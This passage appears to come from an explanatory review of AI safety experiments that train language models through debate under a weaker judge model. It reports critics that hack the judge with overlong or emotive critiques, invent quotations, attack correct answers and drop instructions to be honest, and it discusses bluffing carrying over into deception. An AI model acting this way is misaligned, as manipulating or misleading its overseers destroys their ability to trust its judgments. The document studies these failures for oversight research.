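A rebuttal did not help the normal judge. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that when judges could check a critique themselves, one critique gave almost all the gain. The weak judge, which depended more on what the debaters told it, gave better verdicts with a rebuttal. Its critics often invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and a rebuttal let the solver correct them. Solvers also used the extra turn to make accusations and write in capital letters,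 so the improvement did not come from either side being more civil.

### Critics that hack the judge

The critic also has an incentive to hack the judge, because it gets more reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy collapsed in such runs. If the critic defeats every solution, good and bad attempts get almost the same reward, so the solver learns little.

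Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, kept the game balanced. The critic could still reason privately at any length. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, especially to a judge who needs some background. The limit restricts the critiques that would matter most when a model knows something its overseer doesn't. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will by default teach players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

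The standard instructions told the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. A version told to give the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way. The reward also led the solver to ignore instructions to give convincing wrong answers, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. It reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

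Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind a dishonest critic, because they plan to keep only the solver's first answer when people use the model. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side whatever the truth. The comparison leaves out that the critic and the solver are the same model. About half of that model's training rewards it for winning arguments, sometimes by bluffing, and the habit could carry over to its other work. Using separate models would reduce the risk but take twice the memory. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to later research.

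They also tested whether the right incentive would improve the critic. Using correct answers and a fixed solver, they trained one critic to say whether each solution was right, and it learned to do so fairly well. They rewarded another for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either way, a critic that can detect a wrong answer can still fail to convince the judge.

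### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less reassuring result. They also trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected those solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic would agree with the solution and then denounce it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

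A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because training compares several attempts at the same problem, and the order of their rewards matters more than their level. Suppose harsh critiques cut a correct solution's chance of being accepted from 90% to 20%, and a wrong solution's from 50% to 5%. The judge now rejects most correct work, but correct solutions still get a higher average reward, so training favours them. This stops working if the critic becomes so persuasive that both chances fall to zero. It also doesn't help a developer who wants to trust the judge's verdict on a particular answer.

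Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, and their model could already solve most of them and judge most solutions to them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). The DeepMind model still had to learn both to solve and to criticise. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the critic's word limit could also explain the difference. The DeepMind critic also dominated the game when it could write freely, and the critic in the other experiment could write several hundred words at a time. Running both experiments with the same word limit would help separate the explanations. Carro and colleagues cite both results and describe preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

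It is also unclear whether the critic needs to be trained. In an experiment by the research group Arcadia Alignment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, and the researchers calculated what would happen if the judge chose its favourite from a random sample of the solutions to each problem. On programming problems, choosing from larger samples lowered accuracy, which is a form of judge hacking. Adding a critique fixed this, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary tests that a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

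These findings may be compatible. Sampling can find a solution that happens to fool the judge, but it can't teach the solver a trick that works on every problem, as impersonating the judge did. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the solver's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. A fixed critic might catch the occasional wrong solution that sampling turns up, but fail against a solver that has had thousands of attempts to learn what the critic misses.

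### Right answers and sound reasons

Although the debaters argued about reasoning, the judge was told to rule only on whether the final answer was correct. A solver who reached the right answer by a bad argument was supposed to win, even if the critic exposed the flaw. The experiment therefore tested debate as a substitute for an answer key, and its accuracy figures can't show whether the solver's reasons improved.

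The rule also makes the judge's work harder. Debate is supposed to let a judge settle a dispute by checking one small point, but a flawed step doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong, so the judge has to solve the whole problem to be certain. Asking the judge whether the solution is a valid proof would remove that need and reward sound reasoning, as DeepSeek's proof graders do. However, measuring the judge's mistakes would then require experts or a formal checker.

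### A solver that overtakes its judge

The judge scored 66.7% when it tried the validation problems itself. The solver started slightly below that and peaked at 74.7%, so it learned to solve problems that its judge probably couldn't. It could do this because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. But the solver trained without a critic also overtook the judge, by about six points, before its accuracy fell, so the critic mainly helped by keeping the solver ahead.

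The judge in this experiment had a good chance of following every argument. Flash and Flash Lite have similar designs and were trained on similar data, so the judge probably had the concepts the solver used. People overseeing a model that uses concepts new to them would not have this advantage. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. This would keep the gap between judge and solver smaller, but any blind spots the generations share could go unnoticed.

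The judge's instructions even ruled out some unfamiliar reasoning. The judge could accept standard undergraduate results without proof, but a solver that relied on an advanced result had to prove it in full or lose. This rule is a sensible defence against invented theorems, but it also meant that a solver with a better method had to explain it in terms the judge already accepted. That is feasible for a competition problem but might take hundreds of pages in research mathematics.

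Brown-Cohen and Kenton next want to try debate on tasks with no clear right answer. They would use a stronger judge, kept out of training, to measure whether the solver has really improved. That can work for experiments on small models, but a developer training the most capable model in the world would have no stronger judge to use.
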